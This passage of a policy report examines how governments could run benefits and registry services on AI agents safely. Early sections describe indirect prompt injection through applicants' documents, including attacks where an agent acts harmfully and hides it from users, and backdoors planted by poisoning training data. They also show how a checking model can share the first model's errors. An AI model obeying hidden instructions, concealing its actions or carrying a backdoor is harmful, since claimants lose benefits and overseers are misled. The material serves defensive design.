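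The first method is called indirect prompt injection. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text. If an applicant's letter contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it as if it came from the ministry. The attacker doesn't need to break into anything, because a benefits office has to accept documents from the public. An attacker could use this method to try to get a claim approved, reveal someone else's file, or keep a warning out of the summary that an official reads.

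The largest public test was a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and, in most scenarios, keep any sign of it out of the agent's final message to the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

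Contestants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually know less, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper limit for single-step attacks. They did not test attackers who adapt over several exchanges with the agent. They also ran most models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, which may have made the models easier to fool.

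Newer models have done better, mostly in tests by the companies that make them. The table's figures for OpenAI's models come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and those for Anthropic's models come from VentureBeat and The Decoder.

| Model | Test of hidden instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
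| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated attacker | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browsing, without added safeguards | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browsing, with safeguards | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browsing in Anthropic's own software | 0% in 129 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's test, after 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test, after 15 attempts | 2.0% |

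The tests differ too much to rank the two companies, but each company's newer model resisted attacks better than its older one. OpenAI tested Astra with GPT-Red, the same automated attacker it used to train the model, so an attacker built by someone else might find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed. Automation also makes attackers stronger. In a copy of Gray Swan's competition, OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

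A low rate can still be too high for a government. At 0.21%, someone who submitted 1,000 documents would get about two past the model on average, and could then reuse whatever worked. Dziemian and colleagues found one group of nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on nine models.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Because no model resists every attack, an office also has to limit what a deceived agent can do. Dziemian and colleagues call for systems that restrict an agent's abilities and keep untrusted text away from the part that decides what to do next. The software developer Willison (2026) still advises against using agents where a hidden instruction could do irreversible damage, even though 6,000 attempted attacks failed in one test.

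In a benefits office, one agent could be limited to reading the applicant's documents and filling in a fixed form with the employer's name, the dates of work and the wages. It would have no access to other people's files or payments. Ordinary software would check that each entry was a valid name, date or amount, and a second agent would see only the form. An order to change a bank account, hidden in the documents, would have no effect because the first agent cannot change accounts and the form has no space for the order.

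A false wage could still get through, since the form is meant to collect a wage. To catch it, the office would have to compare it with the employer's report or have a person check it. Narrow permissions therefore prevent the worst actions more reliably than they prevent wrong decisions. They also make agents less useful, so a government in a hurry to automate may be tempted to loosen them.

### Corrupted training data

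An attacker can also tamper with a model before a ministry uses it. One way is to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data to plant one, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of corrupted documents in a model's training data mattered much more than their percentage. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents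 into the training data. Each contained some ordinary text, the trigger and then gibberish, so that a model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 corrupted documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, even though the largest were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data for the 13-billion-parameter models.

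The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack needed about the same number of corrupted examples whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

The study does not prove that anyone could do this to a model that governments use today. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later training that turns a model into a safe assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. The planted behaviours were also simple, and the largest model was small by current standards. Making an agent approve certain claims without looking suspicious might take many more documents, or might not work.

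Fine-tuning is probably the greater risk for a ministry, because the ministry may supply the examples itself. If it trained a model on past benefit decisions, a corrupt employee or contractor could plant a backdoor by adding a few hundred false ones. Ordinary tests would probably miss the backdoor, because the model would behave normally until the trigger appeared in its input. Running an open-weight model on the state's own computers does not remove a backdoor already in the model's files.

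The ministry can record where each training example came from, require a second person to approve additions, and keep an earlier version of the model to return to. It should also keep checking real decisions after launch, since tests may not include the trigger.

### False entries in records

The third method changes the data an agent relies on, not the model. If someone alters a claimant's income or date of birth in a register, an agent can follow every rule correctly and still reach the wrong decision, and a more robust model wouldn't prevent this. Michigan's software made a similar error without any attacker because it averaged wages over a quarter and treated the average as the claimant's actual pay for each week.

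A backup that has copied the false entry won't reveal it, so the office needs to check the entry against an independent source, such as a payslip, an older offline copy or the claimant. The register should also keep the old value whenever an entry changes, and record the time of the change and the account that made it. An agent that only needs to read a register should not have permission to write to it.

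### When a second model makes the same mistake

A government might have a second model check the first. This works well only if the two make different mistakes, and several studies have found that models often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. In another set, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

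The researchers also simulated 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model to invite the top quarter of the same applicants to interview. About 20% of the applicants received no invitations, compared with about 0.3% if the employers had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were no doubt unsuitable, so the simulation does not measure unfairness. But it suggests how the housing, benefits and tax offices could each refuse someone whom models tend to misjudge.

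The pattern continues in newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent models would. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. The researchers convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

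independent judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

For three models, this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. The formula measures how much independent evidence the models provide together but does not predict the accuracy of their majority vote.

Suppose an office handles 100,000 claims a year, using one model to decide them and a second to check the decisions, and each model gets 8% of the claims wrong. If their errors were independent, the second model would miss 640 of the first one's 8,000 mistakes. If the errors had a correlation of 0.56, it would miss about 4,800.

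The study closest to government work, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. The vote did worse partly because the models shared errors and partly because it counted weak models equally with strong ones. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote did not always select it. A few questions were faulty or relied on documents the models had not received, and an agent with access to the current law might do better.

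Other evidence is more encouraging. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation between the errors of Claude and Gemini across 62 tasks, although the other models made very similar errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that groups of models chosen for their differences gave fewer wrong answers on all ten tests than equally capable but less varied groups. The gain was modest. On one general-knowledge test, wrong answers fell from 9.9 to 9.0 per 100.

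How much a second model helps also depends on the task. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often every model fails at once, since no way of combining their answers can fix those cases. All the models failed on 5.2% of questions in a mathematics test, but on none of 130 questions in a difficult science test. An office would have to measure this rate on its own claims.

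Using one system everywhere also has advantages. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) notes that it promises more consistent decisions, and questions whether it raises the risk that the same people are shut out everywhere. It can also make a known error easier to fix, because the government has to correct only one system. But someone has to discover the error first, and comparing offices will not reveal a mistake that every office's model makes.

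### Checking a sample by hand

Regular checks by people are a better way to find errors that models share. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the models' accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of cases with trusted answers. A benefits office could build such a set by having experienced officials decide a random sample of claims each week.

Checking even a small sample would have exposed MiDAS's errors. If the agency had rechecked 50 of the software's fraud findings in the first month, it would have found about 42 wrong ones, based on the later reversal rate. At an hour per case, this would have taken one official less than two weeks.

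Rarer errors take larger samples to detect. If 2% of decisions are wrong, an office has to check about 150 at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Targeted attacks are even harder to detect this way. If an attacker has corrupted 10 of 100,000 decisions, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including any of them. The office should therefore also check the cases an attacker would most want to influence, such as large payments and claims with newly changed bank details.

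The officials need to work from the original documents and decide before they see the agent's answer. Otherwise they may repeat its mistakes, as Michigan's investigators probably did, or simply agree with it. They need to check approvals as well as refusals. Bridge Michigan reports that the same agency later paid billions of dollars to real fraudsters during the pandemic, and that an audit found over $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes.

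### Appeals

Appeals can reveal errors that a sample misses, because claimants know facts that are not in the file. The woman in the earlier example knows which weeks she worked. But she can appeal only if she receives a notice that explains the finding and gives her time to respond. A person also needs to hear the appeal, because the same model, or one that makes similar errors, might give the same answer.

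An office can also use appeals to detect when its decisions are going wrong. In the year to September 2016, Michigan's judges changed 41% of all the agency decisions that came before them. An agency could track this rate every month for each type of decision and stop automatic decisions when the rate rose above a set limit. It would still need to sample decisions, because people rarely appeal against a payment they should not have received.

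If the state collects a debt before an appeal is decided, winning may come too late to save the person's home. An agency could let software flag suspected fraud but require an official to examine the evidence before the agency stops benefits or seizes wages. Michigan adopted part of this safeguard in August 2015, when it began requiring trained staff to make every fraud finding.

### Logs that allow reversal

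To reverse a wrong decision, an office has to know how the system reached it. A useful log would keep the documents and register entries as they were at the time, the version of the model, its instructions, each action it took and the final decision. The office needs this log because a successful attack may leave no trace in the agent's own account. The log should be stored on a separate system where the agent can add entries but cannot change or delete them.

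Dziemian and colleagues point out that records of agents' actions are often too long and complex for people to inspect, so a log is more useful for tracing an error someone has already found than for finding new ones. If an official discovers that one version of a model misread dates from March to June, the office can search for every claim that version handled where a date affected the result, and correct those claims without waiting for each person to complain.

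Some consequences cannot be corrected. The office can refund a penalty, but it cannot easily return a house that someone else has since bought. The harder a decision is to undo, the stronger the case for a waiting period and a person's approval before it takes effect.

The government also needs logs to work out which decisions an attacker has tampered with. If it knows that a few hundred are affected but cannot tell which ones, it must either keep paying claims it no longer trusts or stop the service while staff recheck everything. Stopping would turn a small integrity failure into an availability failure for everyone. With a reliable log, the government could suspend only the suspect decisions and keep paying everyone else.

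## Data embassies: what Estonia's servers in Luxembourg can and cannot do

A reliable log lets a government undo an AI agent's wrong decisions, but only if the log and the registers survive. Estonia protects its registers by keeping copies in a data embassy that opened in Luxembourg in 2018. The site works as a backup, but in November 2026 officials were still building the systems that would let them run core services from abroad.

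Published accounts mention no AI among the systems in Luxembourg, so the case applies to AI-run states only by analogy. The analogy is close for such a state's registers, but Estonia's experience covers only part of what AI agents would need.

### From diplomatic bags to a server room

From 2005, Estonia copied databases to hard drives and sent them to its embassies in diplomatic bags, according to *Estonia's Data Embassy Initiative* (Kolessova, 2023). This master's thesis is based on interviews with five people, most of whom helped create the data embassy. Planners also considered putting servers inside the embassies, but embassy staff might lack the skills to maintain them or fight off a cyberattack, and an embassy may not control its own telecommunications. A professional data centre in a friendly country avoided both problems.

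Euronews (2019) reports that Estonia also tested a commercial cloud with Microsoft in 2014 but did not choose it. A former chief information officer of the government told Kolessova that larger countries might use control over the data to manipulate Estonia.

Britain was Estonia's first choice to host the data embassy. DCD's *Estonia to create data embassy in Luxembourg* reports that Estonia turned to Luxembourg because of uncertainty over Brexit, while one of Kolessova's interviewees blamed technical and bureaucratic complications.

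### What the treaty protects

The two prime ministers signed the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg* (2017) on 20 June 2017. Luxembourg provides a dedicated, fully working space in a data centre, and Estonia pays rent and owns the equipment inside.

| Subject | Rule in the agreement |
|---|---|
| Entry | Luxembourg's officials need the approval of Estonia's authorised representative, except in a fire or similar emergency |
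| Premises and data | Exempt from search, requisition and seizure by a court |
| Equipment | Immune from every form of legal process |
| Communications | Free from censorship, with the same priority as an embassy's after a major interruption |
| Protection | Luxembourg must guard the site as well as it guards its own |
| Disputes | Three arbitrators make a final and binding decision |
| Ending | Either country can leave with 24 months' notice |

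Luxembourg's police could not, for example, copy the population register during a criminal investigation, and a company that Estonia owed money could not have the servers seized. The exception for emergencies gives up a little of this protection for safety by letting firefighters enter without Estonia's permission, which they would need at an ordinary embassy.

The agreement also covers uncertainty about who represents Estonia. After the agreement ends, Luxembourg may hand the data and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If Luxembourg cannot identify that person, it must protect them as it would its own archives and give them only to a legal representative of Estonia. This would matter most if a foreign power occupied the country and installed its own officials in Tallinn, but the agreement doesn't set out how Luxembourg should decide between rival claimants.

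The agreement gives strong protection to a particular room and what Estonia keeps there, but it covers nothing else and transfers no territory. International and European Union law govern it, and Luxembourg's own law fills the gaps where applicable. Officials have sometimes described the arrangement in broader terms. Siim Sikkut, then the Estonian government's chief information officer, told Euronews, "It's our territory, our jurisdiction," and the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg* calls such data centres the sovereign territory of the country that owns the data.

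### Why the Vienna Convention was not enough

Estonia and Luxembourg wrote that their agreement was "in the spirit of" the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty that protects embassies, but that the convention was "not sufficient to set a legal framework" for hosting data.

They did not give their reasons, but the difficulty is fairly clear. The convention protects a diplomatic mission, including its premises, staff and archives. It is not obvious that a locked server room with no diplomats in it counts as a mission, or that a land register counts as part of a mission's archives. The agreement removes the doubt by treating everything Estonia stores there as Estonian archives. All five of Kolessova's interviewees named this legal groundwork as a main challenge.

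Jovan Kurbalija, who writes about diplomacy and technology, objects to calling such a site an embassy. An embassy represents its country, negotiates for it and deals with the host society, and a store of data does none of this. Digital Watch's *Rethinking the digital embassy concept* reports that he would prefer a term such as "diplomatic enclave" or "diplomatic sanctuary". Estonia's government also says, on its promotional site e-Estonia, that the data embassy is not an embassy in the traditional diplomatic sense.

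His objection matters in practice because the word "embassy" suggests that diplomatic protection comes with the servers, when it comes from the agreement. A ministry that rented servers abroad without such a treaty would have only a rental contract, even if it called them an embassy. Mando Rachovitsa of the University of Nottingham focuses more on what states can achieve with the right treaty. In a paper described in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026), she uses Estonia's example to argue that a state can exercise digital sovereignty outside its own territory.

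### The ten databases

Estonia first chose ten databases to copy. ERR News' *National audit office identifies weaknesses in critical database care* lists them with the bodies that owned them in 2018.

| Database | Owner |
|---|---|
| e-File, the court case system | Ministry of Justice |
| Land Register | Ministry of Justice |
| Commercial Register | Ministry of Justice |
| State Gazette (*Riigi Teataja*), the official text of the laws | Ministry of Justice |
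| Land Cadastre | Land Board |
| Treasury information system | Ministry of Finance |
| Register of Taxable Persons | Tax and Customs Board |
| Population Register | Ministry of the Interior |
| Register of Identity Documents | Police and Border Guard Board |
| State Pension Insurance Register | Social Insurance Board |

With these databases, Estonia could establish who its people are, what they own and what its laws are. The list doesn't include health records or the X-Road data-exchange system. A service may also need several databases at once. To pay pensions, for example, officials would probably need the population, pension and treasury systems, each of which had a different owner and IT centre.

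### What the auditors found in 2018

In May 2018, shortly before the data embassy opened, Estonia's National Audit Office reported that five of the ten databases had no copies abroad. If the data centres in Estonia had been destroyed, this data might have been lost.

Officials took copies of the other five databases to Estonian embassies every three months, but nobody had tested whether a working system could be rebuilt from them. The databases' owners told the auditors that they probably couldn't get the copies working quickly and easily, because that would also require working application software and support services.

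Suppose a population register receives 2,000 changes a day, including births, deaths and changes of address. A copy made every three months could lack up to about 182,000 of them, while a copy made every night would lack at most 2,000. But even the nightly copy would be little use to a pension office without software that could read it and someone who knew how to install that software.

The auditors also found that nobody had set criteria for deciding which databases were critical, so the list of ten might have been incomplete. Only two of the ten had received security audits as often as required. Officials complained that they could not get politicians to notice security needs, which are less visible than a new online service. The Baltic Times' *Estonian parlt committee discusses safe preservation of critical databases* (2018) reports that the government had set aside an extra €118 million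 for information technology over four years, but only €9.4 million of it, or 8%, specifically for security.

Auditor General Janar Holm said there was no reason to panic, but noted that many of the databases had no paper records from which officials could recover lost data. Estonia had been preparing for attacks since 2007, so other governments should not assume that their backups work until they have tested them.

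### Copies, backups and live systems

The arrangements that people call a data embassy differ in how much work remains before anyone can use the data.

| Arrangement | Age of the data | Work needed before the service can run |
|---|---|---|
| Stored copy on a drive in an embassy | Up to three months in Estonia's case | Find servers, install the software, load the data and connect users |
| Periodic backup sent over a network | Usually hours or days | Load the data, start the software and connect users |
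| Real-time copy | Usually seconds | Start the software and connect users |
| Live system | Usually seconds | Redirect users, or nothing if both sites already serve them |

A real-time copy can be almost up to date but still useless to the public for days, as South Korea's backups were after the fire.

A 2020 e-Estonia factsheet describes real-time copies of some Estonian databases in Luxembourg and periodic backups of others, and leaves live databases to a second phase. The government now describes the data embassy as able to operate "the most critical services", but other evidence suggests that the second phase is still unfinished. Kolessova found that Estonia's own digital strategy described the site's functionality as limited. In November 2026 Allan Allmere, a technology adviser to the justice and digital ministry, described the state's ability to keep operating in a crisis as the next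 challenge (Cerulus and O'Regan, 2026, *L'Estonia ha un piano digitale per difendersi dalla Russia*).

The evidence of testing is also thin. A former chief technology officer of Estonia told Kolessova in 2023 that the copies in Luxembourg were frequently tested, which would be a clear improvement on 2018. But he worked on the project, and it is unclear from the thesis whether the tests restored whole services or only checked the data. There is no public account of Estonia running a service for its residents from Luxembourg, in an exercise or an emergency. Both countries were satisfied enough to extend their first five-year contract in 2023.

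### Estonia's plan to run services from abroad

Estonia is now preparing for an occupation that would stop its government from operating at home. Cole (2026), in *NATO state drawing up doomsday plan after sealing border with Russia*, calls the goal "doomsday resilience". Tõnu Grünberg, who helped design the plan as a senior ministry official, told Cerulus and O'Regan that all core services should stay fully operational. The government is developing applications for Microsoft Azure, Amazon Web Services and its own state cloud, and moving systems to the data embassy and elsewhere in Europe.

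This would spread the systems over more sites. Kolessova's interviewees considered several locations essential, but Estonia had paused its search for a second data embassy, which was to be outside Europe. The new plan would also use commercial clouds, which Estonia had rejected as a substitute for the data embassy. The 2017 agreement covers only the dedicated space in Luxembourg, so systems on Azure or AWS elsewhere would depend on contracts and on the laws that bind those companies. Cerulus and O'Regan note that a Microsoft outage on 12 November 2026 affected companies and governments around the world.

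On the day of that outage, Britain and Norway announced that they might set up similar digital embassies in each other's territory. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also covers computing power and defence. It is nonbinding, though the two governments hope to follow it with a more specific memorandum, according to Xinhua's *Norway, Britain agree to deepen AI cooperation* (2026).

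### Monaco's duplicate cloud

Monaco covers about two square kilometres, so it has no room for a second data centre at a safe distance from the first. It signed a digital partnership with Luxembourg in December 2018 and an "e-embassy" agreement on 15 July 2021. Luxembourg now hosts what its government calls a digital twin of Monaco's sovereign cloud. Services should be easier to restart from a copy of the whole cloud than from copies of the databases alone. The published accounts do not show that Monaco has ever switched over to the twin.

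Monaco's arrangement also depends on an American supplier. Kolessova reports that both the sovereign cloud and its twin use AWS technology. An agreement with Luxembourg can keep out Luxembourg's police, but it cannot stop the US government from giving Amazon an order. A fault in the AWS software might affect both copies.

Monaco's servers are in the same data centre as Estonia's, in the town of Bissen. The building has duplicate power and cooling equipment, so a single breakdown should not stop it. Both countries could still lose their copies at once in a fire or an attack on the building. If their systems at home were still running, they would have time to make new copies.

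### Four tiers

The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (May 2026) sorts these arrangements into four tiers, from keeping data safe to borrowing another country's computing power.

| Tier | Question it answers | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preservation | Can the state recover its data and systems? | Damaged data, lost access, weak legal protection |
| 2. Technical continuity | Can essential systems run from abroad? | Failover, incompatible systems, lost connections |
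| 3. Operational continuity | Can the state still serve people and exercise its authority? | Unclear legal authority, lost access, loss of citizens' trust |
| 4. Capability | Can the state get enough cloud or AI computing power? | Dependence on a supplier, export controls |

On this scale, Estonia has reached tier 1, is building tier 2 and wants tier 3. Tier 3 is much harder than tier 2 because a land register could run perfectly in Luxembourg while nobody there had the legal authority to approve a sale. The institute regards only tier 1 as relatively well established.

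The paper broadly favours digital embassies and recommends that governments use foreign infrastructure where this makes them more resilient. It does not name the institute's funders, which have included Larry Ellison's foundation. Ellison co-founded Oracle, which sells cloud services to governments. The paper does acknowledge that nobody knows how many governments want such arrangements, that their economics are unproven and that legal promises may not hold in a conflict.

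The fourth tier matters most for AI and has been tried least. ORF Middle East's *The Missing Layer in Twenty-First Century Continuity Strategy* proposes that friendly countries reserve "shadow compute", computing power that a partner could use in a crisis. The paper describes this idea as largely conceptual and reports no known treaty of this kind between major economies.

### What a state run by AI agents would need abroad

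*National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, from Estonia's Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, groups identity, signatures, registers, data exchange, audit and hosting into a "National Trust Backbone" that the state should protect especially well. AI agents need all of these and several other things.

| What the state needs abroad | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Current registers | Agents cannot check who applicants are or what they earn |
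| Model files, or the right to use a supplier's model from there | The software starts but cannot read or decide a claim |
| Computing power | Agents work too slowly or not at all |
| Settings and tools | The same model decides differently or cannot reach the registers |
| Decision logs | Nobody knows which claims the agents have already handled |
| Keys | Staff cannot decrypt the data or sign decisions |
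| People authorised to switch over | The standby waits for an order, or two sites act at once |

Model files are the easiest of these to copy. An open-weight model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 100 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary portable drive. A state that uses a supplier's closed model needs the right to use it from the backup country and enough reserved computing capacity there. Even then, the state could lose access if the supplier's home government ordered a cutoff.

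Computing power is more expensive, because the chips cost money even when idle. Suppose a country's agents handle 20,000 cases a day on 100 chips at home, and the government can afford only 20 more abroad. Those 20 could handle about 4,000 cases a day, so the government would have to decide in advance which fifth of the work to prioritise. Renting chips after an attack would be cheaper, but neighbouring countries might be trying to rent the same ones.

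An agent's settings include its written instructions, its permissions and its connections to other software. Staff change these often, and each change must also be made to the standby in Luxembourg. If parliament raised the income limit for housing benefit in June but the standby still had its May instructions, it would start on time but reject people who qualified under the new limit.

The logs also prevent duplicate payments if they are up to date. If the agents approved 400 payments in a morning and the log abroad lacked the last 100 when the home site failed, the standby would treat those 100 claims as unpaid and might pay them again. Staff could prevent this by comparing the log with the banks' records before letting the agents resume payments.

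The keys that decrypt the data have to be available abroad without being easy to steal. If all of them are in Tallinn, losing the city could make the data in Luxembourg unreadable. If one official holds them, an invader needs to capture only that official. A government can split a key among five people so that any three can use it together, and post some of those people abroad.

The Tony Blair Institute recommends deciding in advance who may order a switch and under what conditions. That person also needs a way to shut out the old site. Otherwise agents in both countries could keep changing the registers, and the state would have two conflicting records of who owned a house. In an occupation, the enemy might control the old site, so officials abroad would need to be able to cancel its access without its cooperation.

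The 2017 agreement with Luxembourg might not cover all the hardware and models that AI agents need. It protects equipment that Estonia owns and uses to store data and information systems. Chips rented from a cloud company, or a model running on its supplier's servers, would fall outside that wording. Estonia could amend the agreement or buy its own chips, but it would be safer to do so before moving AI agents to Luxembourg.

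### Corrupted data

A real-time copy also receives false entries, so the state needs older copies too, and must keep them for longer than an error might go unnoticed. Suppose an intruder starts altering pension records on 1 March and officials notice 40 days later. If the data embassy kept daily copies for only 30 days, every copy would contain false entries. Some errors last much longer; in Michigan, wrong fraud decisions continued for 22 months.

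An older copy would solve only part of the problem, because restoring the pension register from 28 February would also erase 40 days of genuine changes. Officials would have to compare the two versions and investigate the differences.

Estonia protects the data embassy with KSI Blockchain, which lets officials check whether anyone has altered the stored data. But it cannot show that an entry was wrong from the start, or that a person with a valid login was lying.

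### Cut cables

Estonia has accused Russia of damaging undersea data cables. One cut cable would not isolate Estonia, because it also has land connections through Latvia, but several cuts could slow or stop the copying of data to Luxembourg.

Designers can make a register in Estonia wait for its copy in Luxembourg to confirm each change. The distance is about 1,600 kilometres, and light takes about 16 milliseconds to travel there and back through glass fibre, so nobody would notice the wait. The copy would always be complete, but if the connection failed, the register in Estonia would have to stop accepting changes.

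The other option is for the register to keep accepting changes without confirmation from Luxembourg, so the copy there falls behind. Most services would probably prefer this because it keeps offices open. But an attacker could cut the cables first and destroy the data centres a few days later, and every change made in between would be lost. Sending a drive by car or plane each day would limit the loss, much as the diplomatic bags did.

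### The host's reliability

Luxembourg could end the agreement, but Estonia would then have 24 months to move its data, which should be long enough. A sudden breach would be more dangerous, and arbitrators could not help quickly because each side has two months just to appoint one. One of Kolessova's interviewees warned that relations between two countries can worsen unexpectedly, and the Tony Blair Institute adds that a host could use regulatory delays or compliance checks as pressure without openly breaking its promises. Estonia's risk is fairly low because both countries belong to the European Union and NATO.

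A friendly host can also become a target. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that keeps foreign customers' data in its data centres under the law of the customers' own country, but this could not protect the buildings from the drone strikes on the Gulf in March 2026. The Tony Blair Institute warns hosts not to assume that their defence alliances will automatically treat an attack on another state's servers as an attack on the host.

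A second host in another region would reduce both risks. It would also cost more and be one more site to maintain and defend.

### Citizens' connections and identity

Backup servers in Luxembourg help only people who can reach them. RIA's *How to make public services more resilient* describes an online service as a chain that ends with the user's own internet connection, at home or on a phone. If an occupier blocked the internet in Tartu, a pensioner there could not use a service hosted in Luxembourg, however well it was running.

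People also need to prove who they are. A refugee in Finland might have a good internet connection but have left her identity card at home. The copy of the identity documents register would let officials confirm that she had a card, but it would not let her log in. She would need a new card or another form of digital identity, and someone would have to check that she was not an impostor. Estonia's embassies could do this work if they had the equipment, the staff and access to the register.

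Running the state from abroad would therefore be most useful to the government and to people who had left the country. People who stayed but had no connection would need a nearby office that could also work offline.

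## Manual fallback: whether officials can still do the work

In January 2026 Estonia's National Audit Office published *Functioning of critical services in the event of a data outage*, a report on how well the country could maintain emergency help, public warnings, payments between banks and payments by the Treasury without data connections. The auditors concluded that people would generally still have access to all four services, but the services would be seriously impaired.

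The audit does not cover AI. Its comparison with an AI-run state is close for network failures, because an office that loses its connection also loses any AI agent running in a distant data centre. The comparison is weaker for decision-making, because Estonian dispatchers and Treasury staff handle emergencies and payments every day and would not have to relearn the work, as officials in an AI-run state might.

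### Estonia without data connections

The Estonian version of the summary of Riigikontroll's *Riigi teenuste toimimine andmeside katkemise korral* (2026) distinguishes partial from complete connection outages. A partial outage affects some areas or providers, and an agency can prepare for it with a second connection. A complete outage stops normal service throughout Estonia, so an agency needs a separate link, such as a satellite, or a way to work offline.

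Telephone calls in Estonia also depend on data connections, so in an outage people may not be able to reach the emergency number, 112. Those who can't get through would have to go to a police station, a rescue unit or an ambulance provider. Staff at the Emergency Response Centre would record events on paper and carry out normally automated steps by other means. They would also have trouble contacting crews already on the road. The auditors expect help to arrive later than usual, but the public summary gives no estimate of the delay.

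In a complete outage, public radio, through the station Vikerraadio, would be the only national channel that could carry public warnings without delays or problems. The authorities could not send warnings to mobile phones, display them on television or start the sirens centrally. A radio warning would reach only people listening to a working radio.

Estonia's central bank, Eesti Pank, and the commercial banks have agreed on a way to send payment information without data connections. Instant payments would stop and money would take much longer to arrive, according to the National Audit Office's *The state can maintain a number of critical services* (2026). Card payments might not work at all. People would then need cash, but the auditors did not assess whether they could get it.

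The Treasury pays public employees and suppliers through an online application. If the application is running, the Ministry of Finance can connect users to it by satellite. If the application is down, agencies can send their payment details by email or on paper, after checking every name and amount themselves. Email also needs a data connection, so it helps only if the network still works. The finance minister told the auditors that cash is the only alternative in a complete outage.

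Three other bodies pay pensions, sickness benefits and unemployment benefits, so the audit does not establish whether pensioners would get their money.

### What Estonia had practised

The auditors looked at exercises held between 2020 and June 2025.

| Service | Fallback in a data outage | Practice so far |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency calls | Help in person and records on paper | Practised for software failures, but not for a data outage |
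| Sirens | Another way of starting them | Not tested in practice |
| Payments between banks | The method agreed with Eesti Pank | Partly tested |
| Treasury payments | Cash for state agencies | Practised with Eesti Pank |

If only the software fails in an emergency centre, the telephones still ring and dispatchers can call an ambulance crew. In a data outage, they may lose incoming calls and contact with crews at the same time, so practising only with paper forms does not fully prepare them.

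The auditors also found gaps in the plans for restoring connections. The Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs wants telecommunications companies to reconnect the emergency centres first, but neither its plan nor theirs explains how to do this or what resources it would take. The plans cover the loss of international connections but not breaks in cables inside Estonia or the companies' need for fuel. The ministry had held exercises, but it did not always correct the weaknesses they revealed or record why it chose to correct some and not others.

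The justice and digital minister replied that there was no current need to change the emergency plan, but the ministry intends to use the recommendations when it reviews the companies' new plans in 2026. The interior minister said that the ministry had bought equipment to make communication with emergency crews more reliable, and that since the second half of 2025 the Rescue Board had been working on other ways to start the sirens. The interior ministry was still considering whether to practise emergency calls and public warnings in a data outage. The finance minister promised to analyse possible improvements.

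Despite its preparations, Estonia had not rehearsed this failure for emergency calls, where a delay of minutes can be fatal. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the other gaps are, because the full report is restricted to official use for five years.

### Costa Rica, 2022

Costa Rica's government had to work without its computer systems for about two months. On the night of 17 April 2022, the criminal group Conti attacked the Ministry of Finance with ransomware, software that encrypts files so their owner cannot use them without buying a key. The attackers targeted 27 public institutions, and the first attack disabled the tax portal and the customs system, according to CCDCOE's *Costa Rica ransomware attack (2022)*. A second group, Hive, attacked the public health service on 31 May.

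Costa Rica was not a pioneer of digital government. The credit-rating agency Moody's notes in *FAQ on the sovereign credit implications of recent cyberattacks* (2022) that the country scored better on cybersecurity than its neighbours but far below the United States. A state can evidently depend heavily on a tax portal and a customs system even if it has automated little else.

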